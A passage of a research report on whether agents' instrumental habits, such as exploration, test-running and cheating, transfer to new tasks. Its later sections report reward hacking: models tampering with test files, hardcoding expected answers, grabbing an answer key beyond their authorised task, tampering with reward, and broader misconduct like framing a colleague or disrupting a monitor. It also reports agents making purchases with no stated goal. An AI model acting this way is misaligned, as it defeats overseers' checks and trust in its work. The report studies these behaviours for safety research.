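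Simply choosing the levels on which an agent scores lowest does not work, because many of them are impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in Cheese in the Corner, the store filled with mazes in which walls cut the agent off from the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the stored levels were impossible, compared with about 18% of the program's ordinary levels. The agents did badly even on ordinary levels. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an impossible level has no regret.

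### Why Keys and Chests was harder

The most important failure came in Keys and Chests, the game closest to an overshooting habit, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it had to estimate regret from experience. It estimated regret as the agent's highest score so far on a level minus its current average on that level. This works only if the agent has done well on the level at some point.

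Suppose a maze has 10 keys and 3 chests, and the agent usually opens one chest before time runs out. If it has never opened more than one, its estimated regret is about zero, although it could be missing two chests. In a maze with 10 chests, the agent is more likely to open an extra one by luck, which raises its best score and therefore its estimated regret. Such estimates could steer training away from the mazes where the habit does the most harm.

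The exact calculation avoided this problem, but it required a small game. A program found the best route through each maze by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. Nobody could do the same for a three-dimensional world with other players. Abdel Sadek and colleagues identify better estimates of regret as a main task for future work.

The XLand agent's task filter, which removed tasks the agent already did well, shows how a curriculum can hide an overshooting habit. An agent that wasted a few steps looking around a room where the target was in plain view would still score highly, so the filter would reject the room as too easy, even though training there could have taught the agent when not to look. A regret-based curriculum would count the wasted steps, but it would still rank the room below any task on which the agent lost more reward.

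### Does the agent value the keys?

Langosco and colleagues describe an agent that gives up reward to collect useless keys as having learned "a simple behavioral objective" of collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They use such terms for what the agent appears to pursue, and they say their work does not demonstrate a learned optimisation process inside the network. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization likewise doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally or to want to pursue it. Both definitions leave open whether an agent that seems to want keys for their own sake has an intrinsic goal in the sense of this report.

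A simpler account explains the extra keys equally well, and it doesn't require the agent to value having a key. Training may have given the agent a rule such as "if there is a key within reach, fetch it; otherwise go to a chest". In the training mazes, this rule would have worked almost as well as one that also counted the chests. The agent therefore had little occasion to learn when to stop fetching keys, so it keeps fetching them.

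The shield experiment slightly favours this account. The agents trained on 25-step episodes collected too many shields after the monsters had gone, but they didn't ignore apples, so their behaviour was somewhere between always putting shields first and doing so only when there were monsters. This could easily result from an imprecisely learned trigger, but also from valuing both shields and apples. The success of 100-step training is consistent with both explanations, since longer episodes could teach agents when to stop following a rule or prevent an unwanted goal from forming.

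The agent still found its way to the keys in new test mazes, which is some evidence that it learned more than a fixed sequence of movements. Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal measure of whether a path is better explained by an agent pursuing some goal or by a simple device that follows rules. In a small grid world, the measure gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong location was goal-directed. But the researchers had written the program that produced the path, and the devices in the comparison could detect only the square in front of them. A stored rule for walking to a fixed corner would easily pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that an agent values what it reaches.

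The network trained on CoinRun has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. The training algorithm uses the estimates to improve the choices. The estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall where the level normally ended, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases in which it got there. It should have stayed at the wall if it had been pursuing what its own estimates rated most highly. The estimates and the actions pointed to different goals, and it would be hard to say which of them the agent valued.

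An agent with an intrinsic goal should find new ways to reach it, like the agent that walks round a screen to complete its view of a room. The agents in Keys and Chests are badly suited to testing this because their networks have no memory. If a lever in the maze produced keys, an agent that pulled it by accident could not remember the result and use it again. Researchers could give an agent with memory, such as the Adaptive Agent, time to discover the lever and then a choice between pulling it for useless keys and opening a chest.

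One detail of the original experiment suggests that seeing a key was enough to trigger the behaviour. The top right corner of the screen shows the keys the agent is carrying, and occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures while there were still chests to open. An agent that valued possessing keys would gain nothing by this, since it already had the keys shown, but an agent that headed for anything resembling a key would behave this way. The agent may also simply have mistaken the pictures for more keys in the maze, in which case the error reflects its vision more than its goal.

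## Do useful habits transfer in language-model agents?

Language-model agents carry some useful habits over to new kinds of task. In the clearest example, after training on office work, a model tested its code almost twice as often when it wrote software. But most studies of transfer have measured task success rather than habits. In one of them, training in a single environment nearly always made agents perform worse in the others.

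A language-model agent combines a network that writes text with software that acts on what the network writes. At each turn, the network reads a description of the situation and writes an action, such as a search query or a command, often after writing out some reasoning. Its memory is its context, the limited amount of text it can look back over. Before it is trained on tasks, the network learns from a huge body of human writing, so a habit that appears on a new task may have come from that writing.

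### Making use of a failed attempt

The Adaptive Agent learned to experiment by attempting each training task several times. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach, meta-reinforcement learning, to a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The paper's method, LaMer, gives the agent up to three attempts at a task. After a failure, the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The task then restarts from the same position, with the earlier attempts and reflections in the agent's context.

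Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each attempt separately, so a failed attempt earns nothing even if it reveals what the agent needed to know. LaMer gives earlier attempts a share of later rewards. The return for an action in the first attempt is

G = g₁ + 0.6·g₂ + 0.36·g₃

where g₁ is the discounted reward still to come in that attempt, and g₂ and g₃ are the discounted rewards from the second and third attempts. The training also rewards each reflection according to the result of the attempt that follows it.

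An invented example shows how this changes what the agent should do. A direct player has a 50% chance of success on every attempt. An exploring player tries less obvious moves first, which lowers its chance to 40% on the first attempt but raises it to 80% on each later attempt. Play stops at the first success, which is worth 1.

| Player | Value if only the first attempt counts | Value over three attempts | Chance of success within three |
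|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 | 0.70 | 88% |
| Exploring | 0.40 | 0.72 | 98% |

Ordinary training would favour the direct player, while LaMer would narrowly favour the exploring one. LaMer would also favour the direct player if the weights on the later attempts were much lower than 0.6 and 0.36.

The real results show a similar pattern. Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with the best of four ordinary reinforcement-learning methods on two puzzle games and a simulated online shop. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and in MineSweeper the player uncovers cells while avoiding hidden mines. The table gives success rates as percentages.

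| Task | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

Within three attempts, LaMer leads by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract gives the gains as 11, 14 and 19%, with the MineSweeper and Webshop figures swapped.) On the first attempt, LaMer does worse than ordinary training on MineSweeper and Webshop. The Adaptive Agent showed no such loss when it had more trials ahead of it.

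LaMer may be giving up some early success to gather information, as the exploring player does. It also had less practice at first attempts, because for each training task it made 8 series of up to 3 attempts, while the ordinary agent made 24 separate attempts.

The ordinary agent in this comparison had no record of its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same memory and reflections as LaMer, its success rate within three attempts rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell slightly on Webshop. LaMer still led by 8 points on Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 15 on Webshop. Some of LaMer's original advantage therefore came from having a memory during the test, but most came from its training.

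### Did LaMer explore more?

Jiang and colleagues did measure one aspect of behaviour, the variety of an agent's attempts. They sampled several attempts at the same task, grouped the identical ones, and calculated the entropy

H = − Σ p · log p

where p is the share of attempts in each group. If eight attempts are all the same, the entropy is zero. If all eight differ, it is 3 (with logarithms to base 2). Ordinary training reduced variety the most. LaMer kept more of it, and the untrained model had the most of all.

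The untrained model also had the lowest success rate, so variety alone is a poor sign of useful exploration. Two MineSweeper attempts count as different if the agent uncovers the same safe cells in a different order, even though it learns the same thing from both. A better measure would be how much each attempt narrows down where the mines could be.

Written reflections contributed a good deal to LaMer's success. Agents that kept only their reflections did better on all three tasks than agents that also kept a full record of their attempts. On Sokoban, agents succeeded 56.4% of the time with reflections alone and 34.8% with the record alone. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give shorter and more focused guidance.

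However, reflections can be useful even when their reasoning is unsound. In one MineSweeper sample, the agent says that a cell is not adjacent to any uncovered cell, then says in the next sentence that it is adjacent to an uncovered cell marked 2. The success rates show that reflections help on average, but not that the agent draws correct conclusions from its mistakes.

The tests on new tasks measured only success. With more boxes or mines than in training, both agents did worse, but LaMer kept a lead of 10 points on the hardest Sokoban setting and 5 points on the hardest MineSweeper setting. Another test used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Agents trained on four kinds of chore, such as heating an object and putting it away, and then attempted two new kinds. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary training,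 and on 50.2% of tasks with two objects, compared with 36.0%.

These chores closely resemble the training tasks, since cooling an object differs from heating one mainly in which appliance the agent uses. LaMer also led by about as much on cleaning an object, a familiar chore (90.2% against 67.9%), as it did on cooling. The agent had become better at chores in this household in general, and the scores don't show how much of that improvement came from a habit of exploring.

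### From guessing games to slot machines

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between tasks that have less in common. Its method, PAPRIKA, uses ten groups of text tasks that all require the agent to gather information. In twenty questions, for example, the agent has to identify a secret topic, and in Battleship it has to find hidden ships on a grid. The other groups include code-breaking, customer service and murder mysteries.

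The agent was built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. For most training tasks, it first made 20 attempts, with settings that encouraged variety. For each task, the team paired the attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns with one that failed or took substantially longer. They trained the model to imitate the better attempt in each pair, and then to prefer it to the other. The model learned from this fixed collection of attempts rather than from continued trial and error.

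Choosing pairs this way discourages too much exploration as well as too little, because an agent that keeps asking questions after it has enough information will lose to one that stops. The agents that collected shields after the monsters had gone had little experience of this kind in training. Tajwar and colleagues distinguish their aim from intrinsic curiosity, which rewards an agent for discovering things whether or not they help with the task.

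In each test of transfer, the team trained the model on nine of the ten groups and tested it on the one left out. One test used a version of the slot-machine problem, in which the agent has 20 tries and must then name the best machine. Training on the other groups raised its success rate from 42.25% to 62.25%. The model also improved on the other left-out groups that the team reports, but the gain on Mastermind, the code-breaking game, was minimal.

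The slot-machine result has two weaknesses. First, the test set for this group contained only one task. Second, a program checks the answers in this group and counts any answer in the wrong format as a failure. Five of the nine training groups also required the agent to reason in writing and then give an answer for a program to check, so the model's score could have risen because it learned to format its answers correctly, without any change in how it chose between machines. Counting how often the model tried each machine before and after training would show whether it had learned to concentrate on the promising ones.

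Besides success, Tajwar and colleagues measured one aspect of behaviour, the number of turns. The trained model solved tasks in fewer turns, which is consistent with better questioning, but a model can also save turns by guessing sooner and being right. For the left-out groups, which test transfer, they report success rates.

After three rounds of training on the game twenty questions, an automatic curriculum raised average success by only 1.4 points over choosing tasks at random. The curriculum favours tasks on which the model's results vary a lot between attempts relative to their average, because training needs a better and a worse attempt to compare.

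### Learning to write advice

A lesson from one failed attempt, such as "the key is in the second drawer", may be useless on the next task. A more general lesson, such as "search the closed containers first", may help on many tasks. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) trained models to write general lessons.

The system uses two copies of the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The actor attempts a batch of three or five tasks, with one chance at each. The reflector reads a record of what happened and rewrites the actor's standing instructions for the next batch, which contains different tasks of the same type. Only the reflector is trained, and its reward is the actor's average score when the actor replays the old batch with the new instructions.

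The team tested the reflectors on six types of task that they had not been trained on. Across these types and both batch sizes, the trained reflector did better than an untrained one in eleven of twelve comparisons. For example, when the reflector read three episodes at a time, the success rate at cooling an object in ALFWorld was 42.4% with the untrained reflector and 49.2% with the trained one. But the rate with the original instructions was only 13.3%, so most of the improvement came from an ability to turn experience into advice that the model already had before training.

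In a harder test, reflectors trained only on MiniHack, a set of small grid worlds, had to write advice for ALFWorld. The table gives the actor's success rate in per cent.

| ALFWorld task | Untrained, batches of 3 | MiniHack-trained, batches of 3 | Untrained, batches of 5 | MiniHack-trained, batches of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 89.1 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 83.4 |
| Examine in light | 66.2 | 64.6 | 61.5 | 73.1 |
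| Clean and place | 56.7 | 39.6 | 50.7 | 57.8 |
| Heat and place | 25.0 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Cool and place | 42.4 | 27.6 | 38.8 | 34.0 |
| Pick two | 34.6 | 25.4 | 28.3 | 35.0 |

The actor did worse on all six tasks with the reflector trained with batches of three than with an untrained reflector. That reflector had improved on three of the four new task types within MiniHack, so what it learned helped in one set of environments and hurt in another. The reflector trained with batches of five helped on four of the six tasks, but its average over all six was 54%, only slightly above the 52% of an untrained reflector that reads three episodes at a time.

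Shalev and colleagues attribute the failure to a weaker training signal, since a batch of three difficult tasks often contains no success to learn from. Their explanation is plausible, but they trained only one reflector for each batch size and benchmark. A second training run with batches of three might have given a different result.

They also report that performance kept improving over ten rounds of rewriting, although the training data covered only four. Their graph shows the best result up to each round, so the line cannot fall even if later instructions are worse. If instructions from all ten rounds were equally good, the best would come after the fourth round about 60% of the time. It did so in 32.5% to 55% of cases. Ties count in favour of earlier rounds, which may explain part of the shortfall, but these figures give little support to the claim that performance kept improving.

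The study measured success and included a few samples of the advice. In one, the reflector responds to the actor's trouble cooling things by suggesting the fridge. No training task had involved cooling, but the model could have learned what a fridge is for from text about kitchens. To measure the habit itself, researchers could count how often the advice contains a general rule and how often it only repeats details of the last batch.

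### From office work to software

The best evidence about behaviour comes from *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026). Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI, a company that sells training data, trained a large open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 office tasks. The tasks involved spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web research and similar work, but no software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 turns with tools.

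The team then tested the model on SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent must resolve problems in real codebases. The share of tasks it solved rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. It also improved on held-out office tasks, from 10.0% to 27.5%, and on two outside tests of tool use.

For the software tasks, the team also compared the commands the model ran before and after training. Across 731 tasks, they counted the runs that called a standard testing program and measured how much of the retrieved text the model had already seen in the same run.

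| Behaviour on SWE-Bench Pro | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to look up information, per run | 25.6 | 23.9 |
| Retrieved text already seen in the same run | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| Runs with at least one formal test | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Runs in which an edit followed a passing test | 5.9% | 12.9% |
| Lines added to the code | 415.5 | 111.7 |

After training, the model looked things up about as often but repeated itself less, and it used formal tests in nearly twice as many runs. The office tasks can't have taught it to run a software testing program, so it must have carried over something broader, such as a tendency to check its work. These counts don't depend on whether the benchmark marks solutions correctly, which matters because an OpenAI audit in July 2026 found that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken.

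After training, the model tested much more often but was hardly more likely to keep editing after a test had passed. Among runs with a test, the share with an edit after a passing test was about 16% before training (5.9 / 37.5) and 18% after (12.9 / 73.3). Ritchie and colleagues interpret the overall rise in such edits as a sign that the model checks its work along the way, but the rise is about what one would expect from the greater number of tests.

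The team also closely compared pairs of attempts from before and after training. In one software task, the model had to replace an old component. Before training, it checked that its new functions were available but left other code that still called the old ones. After training, it searched for the remaining uses, changed them and ran a check. Similarly, in an office task, the original model extracted 44 books from part of a library catalogue without checking whether it had read the whole file. The trained model compared two views of the catalogue and confirmed that it had every entry.

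These pairs all come from tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards, 77 of them in SWE-Bench Pro. A gain of 5.8 percentage points on 731 tasks is a net gain of about 42 tasks, so the trained model must have failed about 35 tasks that the original model had solved. Reading the attempts at these tasks, which the paired analysis leaves out, might show whether new habits, such as making smaller changes, sometimes do harm.

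The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate 3,000 successful attempts at office tasks by another model, Kimi K2.6. It may have learned the habit of checking from Kimi, much as the later XLand agents may have learned how to handle objects from their teachers. The comparison covers only the model before and after both stages, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

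Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that they trained one model once and did not isolate which features of the office tasks mattered. Greater persistence or better tool use might explain part of the gain. They also did not compare training on their tasks with an equal amount of software training. Surge AI has a commercial interest in finding that such data improves work in other fields, and no independent team has yet repeated the result.

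### When training makes other tasks harder

Training on office tasks improved performance on software tasks, but training on one kind of task often makes an agent worse at other kinds. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments at a time and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, Sokoban, ALFWorld and SciWorld, a text-based laboratory where the agent carries out experiments.

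The table shows percentage success rates for a model that first learned from example attempts in every environment except Sokoban. Bold figures are for the environment where the model then trained by reinforcement learning.

| Reinforcement learning in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
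| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All twelve scores in unfamiliar environments fell. In a second set of experiments, with a model that had not learned from the examples, four of six scores fell and two rose slightly. The model might have lost useful habits, gained unhelpful ones or forgotten how these environments worked. Liu and colleagues measured only success, so their figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

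The losses were smallest after training in SciWorld and Sokoban. Liu and colleagues noticed that both environments give the agent a lot of text to read and require long sequences of actions. WebShop provides as much text but takes fewer steps, while ALFWorld provides about half as much text. Realism seemed to matter less, since training in Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, led to smaller losses than training in ALFWorld, a simulated home.

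Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, so the team tested one part of it directly. They added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall or a screen showing a shopping page, to half of the training attempts. The task, the available actions and the reward stayed the same. An agent trained this way has to pick out what matters, which is unnecessary when all the text it sees is relevant.

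Adding distracting text helped overall. For the model that had learned from examples, it raised combined success in the unfamiliar environments by 7% when the model trained in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop and 6% in Sokoban. For the other model, the success rates in the results table imply gains of 20 to 30%, less than the paper reports. Most scores were still no higher than before reinforcement learning, so the added text mainly reduced the losses from that training.

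Liu and colleagues also found that letting the model reason step by step during reinforcement learning helped it keep its abilities in other environments. Tajwar and colleagues allowed written reasoning in the slot-machine task so that the agent could apply strategies from other tasks. Reasoning may help because the agent can write down a general rule, such as "try each option before choosing", and apply it to any task, unlike a sequence of commands for one environment. Neither study tests this explanation.

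PAPRIKA's training did not noticeably reduce the model's scores on six standard tests, and the office-trained model improved on every outside test that its developers report. Both models had trained on a wider mix of tasks than any model in this experiment. That fits the pattern in Procgen and XLand, where more varied training transferred better, but the studies differ in too many ways to attribute the different results to variety. They used different models and training methods, and PAPRIKA's standard tests mostly measured knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, not acting in new environments.

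### Predicting what a command will do

An agent might also do better on new tasks because it has learned to predict the results of actions. The Qwen-AgentWorld models, which the Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, describes, specialise in this. Whereas a policy chooses the next action, a world model takes in a situation and an action and produces the next situation. In symbols, the prediction is

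ô₍t+1₎ = f(c, o₁ … o₍t₎, a₁ … a₍t₎)

where c is a description of the environment, o stands for the observations so far and a for the actions, including the latest one. If an agent runs a Python script that needs too much memory, for example, the model has to predict the error message. It does not decide whether to run the script.

The team trained these models on more than 10 million interaction records from seven domains, including web search, computer terminals and Android phones. They report that training on terminal data alone also improved results in three other domains. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on prediction before training it as an agent, which improved results on seven agent benchmarks.

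The first of these results concerns transfer between domains, but the model was trained to predict environments rather than act in them, so the result can't show that a habit of acting carried over. The second result is more relevant because a model that can foresee an error may avoid it. The model would then be working out what helps on the spot, without a stored routine. But prediction also gives the model practice in following long texts and recalling facts, as the Qwen Team points out, and these skills alone could raise benchmark scores. The scores measure only success, so an experimenter would have to examine the agent's actions to see whether it had begun to avoid errors it could predict.

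### Unfamiliar games with no instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests exploration more directly. The agent plays games on a grid without being told the rules or the goal, and has to discover both by acting. Humans can solve all of the games. The score depends on how far the agent gets and how many actions it needs compared with human players, so an agent that wins only after many aimless actions earns little credit.

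The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score from a leading model when the benchmark appeared was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses and reported the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game.

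| Harness | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|
| Standard, the same for every company's models | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter, with context-management features designed by OpenAI | 99.9% |

The foundation uses the first figure for comparison with other models. The second shows what the model can do when better software manages its context, so the 37-point gap is not a gain in the model's own skill. A large effect from context management makes sense in a test of exploration, since the Adaptive Agent's results also depended heavily on its memory.

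The score depends on the number of actions, so it reflects how efficiently an agent explores as well as whether it wins. It doesn't show which actions the agent took to test a rule and which were accidental, though a replay of the games could.

Researchers also can't tell from a high score which training produced the skill. A model might learn to explore from other games, repeated attempts at software problems, or written accounts of how people solve puzzles. To find out, researchers would have to train copies of the same model on different tasks, run them all with the same harness, and compare their first few moves in an unfamiliar game.

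## Do unwanted instrumental habits transfer in language-model agents?

Language-model agents carry some unwanted habits to new tasks. The clearest case is reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learned to tamper with the tests in a number puzzle later copied test answers into their solutions to ordinary programming problems. There is much less evidence that this kind of training makes models seek resources or resist being shut down. One family of open models gave answers suggesting such aims less often after reinforcement learning.

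### Acting without a task

The agents in Keys and Chests fetched keys that were within reach, whether or not any chests were left to open. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models have a similar fault and do what their surroundings suggest instead of what the user asked for. They took 400 moments partway through episodes in three text environments and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They left the record of earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. The instructions let the model ask the user a question instead of acting.

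All five tested models often acted anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and 94.6% in WebShop, the online shop, but only 36.7% in ScienceWorld, the text-based laboratory.

The team then compared two kinds of moment, both with the task blanked out. In one, recent events suggested an obvious next step, such as opening a closed safe after picking up a phone and walking to the safe. In the other, the agent still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol acted.

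| Environment | Next step suggested | Choice still open |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| ScienceWorld | 60.2% | 1.8% |
| WebShop | 100% | 89.2% |

The WebShop comparison has the smallest difference but is the most trustworthy, because the team fixed its two groups before generating any responses. In the other two environments, the team used exploratory rules to sort the moments, and people reviewed the results afterwards. Weaker models distinguished less between the two kinds of moment. For example, Qwen3-8B acted in over 95% of its responses in both kinds of ALFWorld moment.

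Acting without a task can be reasonable when the action could help with many tasks, such as looking around a room, but buying something is harder to defend. In one episode, Qwen3.5-Plus selected grey on a page selling curtains, wrote that nobody had stated the user's goal, took its own click as a sign that the user wanted grey, and bought the curtains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the missing requirements in 920 of its 960 WebShop actions and went ahead each time.

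Few users would type "xxxx", so Liu, Lin and colleagues also ran whole episodes with incomplete or contradictory instructions. If an agent asked about a missing requirement, it received the full task. In 82.2% of 2,250 episodes, the agents asked no questions. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in ScienceWorld was 84% with full instructions and 52% with faulty ones. In ALFWorld, its success rate fell only from 94.7% to 90.0%, probably because a shortened instruction such as "kettle shelf" still contains most of what the agent needs to know.

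### How training weakens the task's influence

To test whether training contributes to this, the team fine-tuned seven models to imitate recorded episodes with complete task descriptions. At intervals, they showed each model a recorded moment with a new task for which the recorded action was wrong. For example, if the recorded action was to select a blue product and the new task required a red one, choosing blue counted as persistence.

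Persistence rose between training steps 20 and 800 in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, it rose from 3.5% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 14.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. Step 20 is a fairer baseline than the untrained model, because the team counted unreadable answers as non-matches and an untrained model may not have learned the answer format. During the same training, the models' attention to the words of the task generally fell, while attention to the current observation rose.

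Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, the only model the team trained this way. Its persistence rose from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop and from 1.4% to about 13% in ALFWorld.

Liu, Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can predict a recorded action either by checking the task or by continuing the sequence of actions so far. Both give the right answer in training, so the model doesn't have to check the task. The CoinRun agents had the same problem when the coin was always at the end of the level. Training Qwen3-8B on all three environments together left persistence in ALFWorld at 7.2%, half the level after training on ALFWorld alone, but made little difference in the other two. In all three, persistence was still higher than before training.

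The team also trained Qwen3-8B on demonstrations that began each response by restating the task, but persistence still rose. In one case, the model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. This behavior looks more like a stored disposition that the surroundings triggered than a calculation about what would help with the stated task.

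The team's remedy is an extra penalty during training. For each recorded response, they measure its average negative log-likelihood, a number that is larger when the model finds the response less predictable. They do this once with the original task and once with a similar but different task, and take the ratio

ρ = L(different task) / L(original task)

A higher ratio means that the response depends more on the task. The penalty applies when the ratio falls below its value at the start of training:

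penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ at the start − log ρ now)

Suppose the two values start at 0.9 and 0.6, so ρ is 1.5. Training then makes the response easy to predict under either task, so the values fall to 0.22 and 0.20 and ρ falls to 1.1. The penalty is 0.3 × (log 1.5 − log 1.1), or about 0.09. The model can avoid this penalty by assigning the response a lower probability when the task is wrong.

On types of task kept out of training, the penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success from 42.5% to 47.6% and reduced persistence. Success improved only when the different task resembled the original one. With randomly chosen tasks, success stayed close to that of ordinary training, perhaps because the response was already unlikely under an unrelated task, so the model had little to learn from the contrast. A version for reinforcement learning reduced persistence in WebShop only from 34.8% to 28.4%,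 which is still almost three times its starting level.

### From one loophole to another

An agent that persists with a suggested action usually gains nothing from its mistake, but reward hacking earns reward, so training can reinforce it directly. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple environment for studying how this habit starts and spreads. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target. It can edit both its solution file and the file containing the tests, and it earns its reward if the tests pass, so it can either solve the puzzle or tamper with the files. The researchers check the arithmetic separately, so they can count exactly how often a model cheats.

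When eight models trained on the puzzle by reinforcement learning alone, only two learned to cheat. The team then had the other six imitate 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. All of these solutions passed the tests, but about 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, passed by cheating. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles, while Llama 3.1-8B still hardly cheated at all.

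The most useful control showed that a small number of cheating examples had made a large difference. When they were removed before Qwen2.5-7B imitated the rest, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly.

To test transfer, Khalifa and colleagues gave the models programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. The models could see only up to three of each problem's tests. Another model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had merely copied their answers or returned fixed values. The share of these solutions judged to be cheating rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after imitation and 17% after reinforcement learning.

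The form of cheating also changed. The models had learned from the puzzle to override the tests, but on HumanEval they wrote the expected answers into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had generalised a disposition to exploit the reward rather than a particular technique. This is plausible, but the new tasks are still close to the old ones, since both involve short programs with visible tests.

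The size of the increase is less certain, because the percentages leave out solutions that failed the visible tests. For example, if a model passed 80 problems honestly and 3 by cheating, cheating would account for about 4% of its passes. If training left it able to solve only 5 honestly, the same 3 cheated solutions would make up 38%. A similar drop could have happened here, because cheating displaced honest solutions during training on the puzzle. Measuring cheated solutions as a share of all problems attempted would show how much the habit itself had grown.

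A second control does link the transfer to the training reward. The team gave cheated solutions only part of the reward and varied the deduction. Larger deductions led to less cheating on other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. Even with the largest deduction, a cheated solution earned a quarter of the full reward, more than a failed one.

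Agents can also carry the habit forward without any change to their weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models in text games with exploitable rules. When the models kept a memory of earlier games, they tended to cheat again once they had started. Instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating but did not end it. This carry-over through memory is more like the Adaptive Agent repeating a successful action in its next trial than like transfer from training.

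### From cheating to wider misconduct

A habit of cheating on programming tasks might also lead to misconduct that has nothing to do with programming. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tested this with four open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They trained the models on programming problems that had three known loopholes. In some runs, they described the loopholes in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. In others, they first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing the loopholes. For comparison, they ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed.

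When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but with documents alone, only the two Olmo models did. The team then gave the models six tests of misaligned behaviour, including one about framing a colleague and one about disrupting a monitor. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses from the Olmo models that had learned from documents.

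| Training run | Average of the six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8 | 65 | 4 |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0 | 39 | 10 |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3 | 25 | 9 |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7 | 15 | 15 |

One test accounts for most of the higher averages. The larger model was significantly more misaligned when trained with the loopholes open than when trained with them closed. The result for the smaller model was less clear, because training with the loopholes closed also made it slightly more misaligned.

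In two of the four models, misalignment had already risen after training on the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so some of it may have come from reading about cheating rather than practising it. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with prompts that described the loopholes, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and its average misalignment went down. They conclude that their models learned to cheat consistently but became more broadly misaligned only in some cases.

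An Anthropic experiment with a much larger model produced more serious misconduct. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues describe training a model on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be exploitable. In later simulations, the model went well outside its authorised task to obtain an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward. The starting model never made an unauthorised attack.

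However, the trained model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no high reward to gain by misbehaving. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the current episode. They describe it as a model that seeks reward on the episode, a type that Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats as a standard case of misaligned AI.

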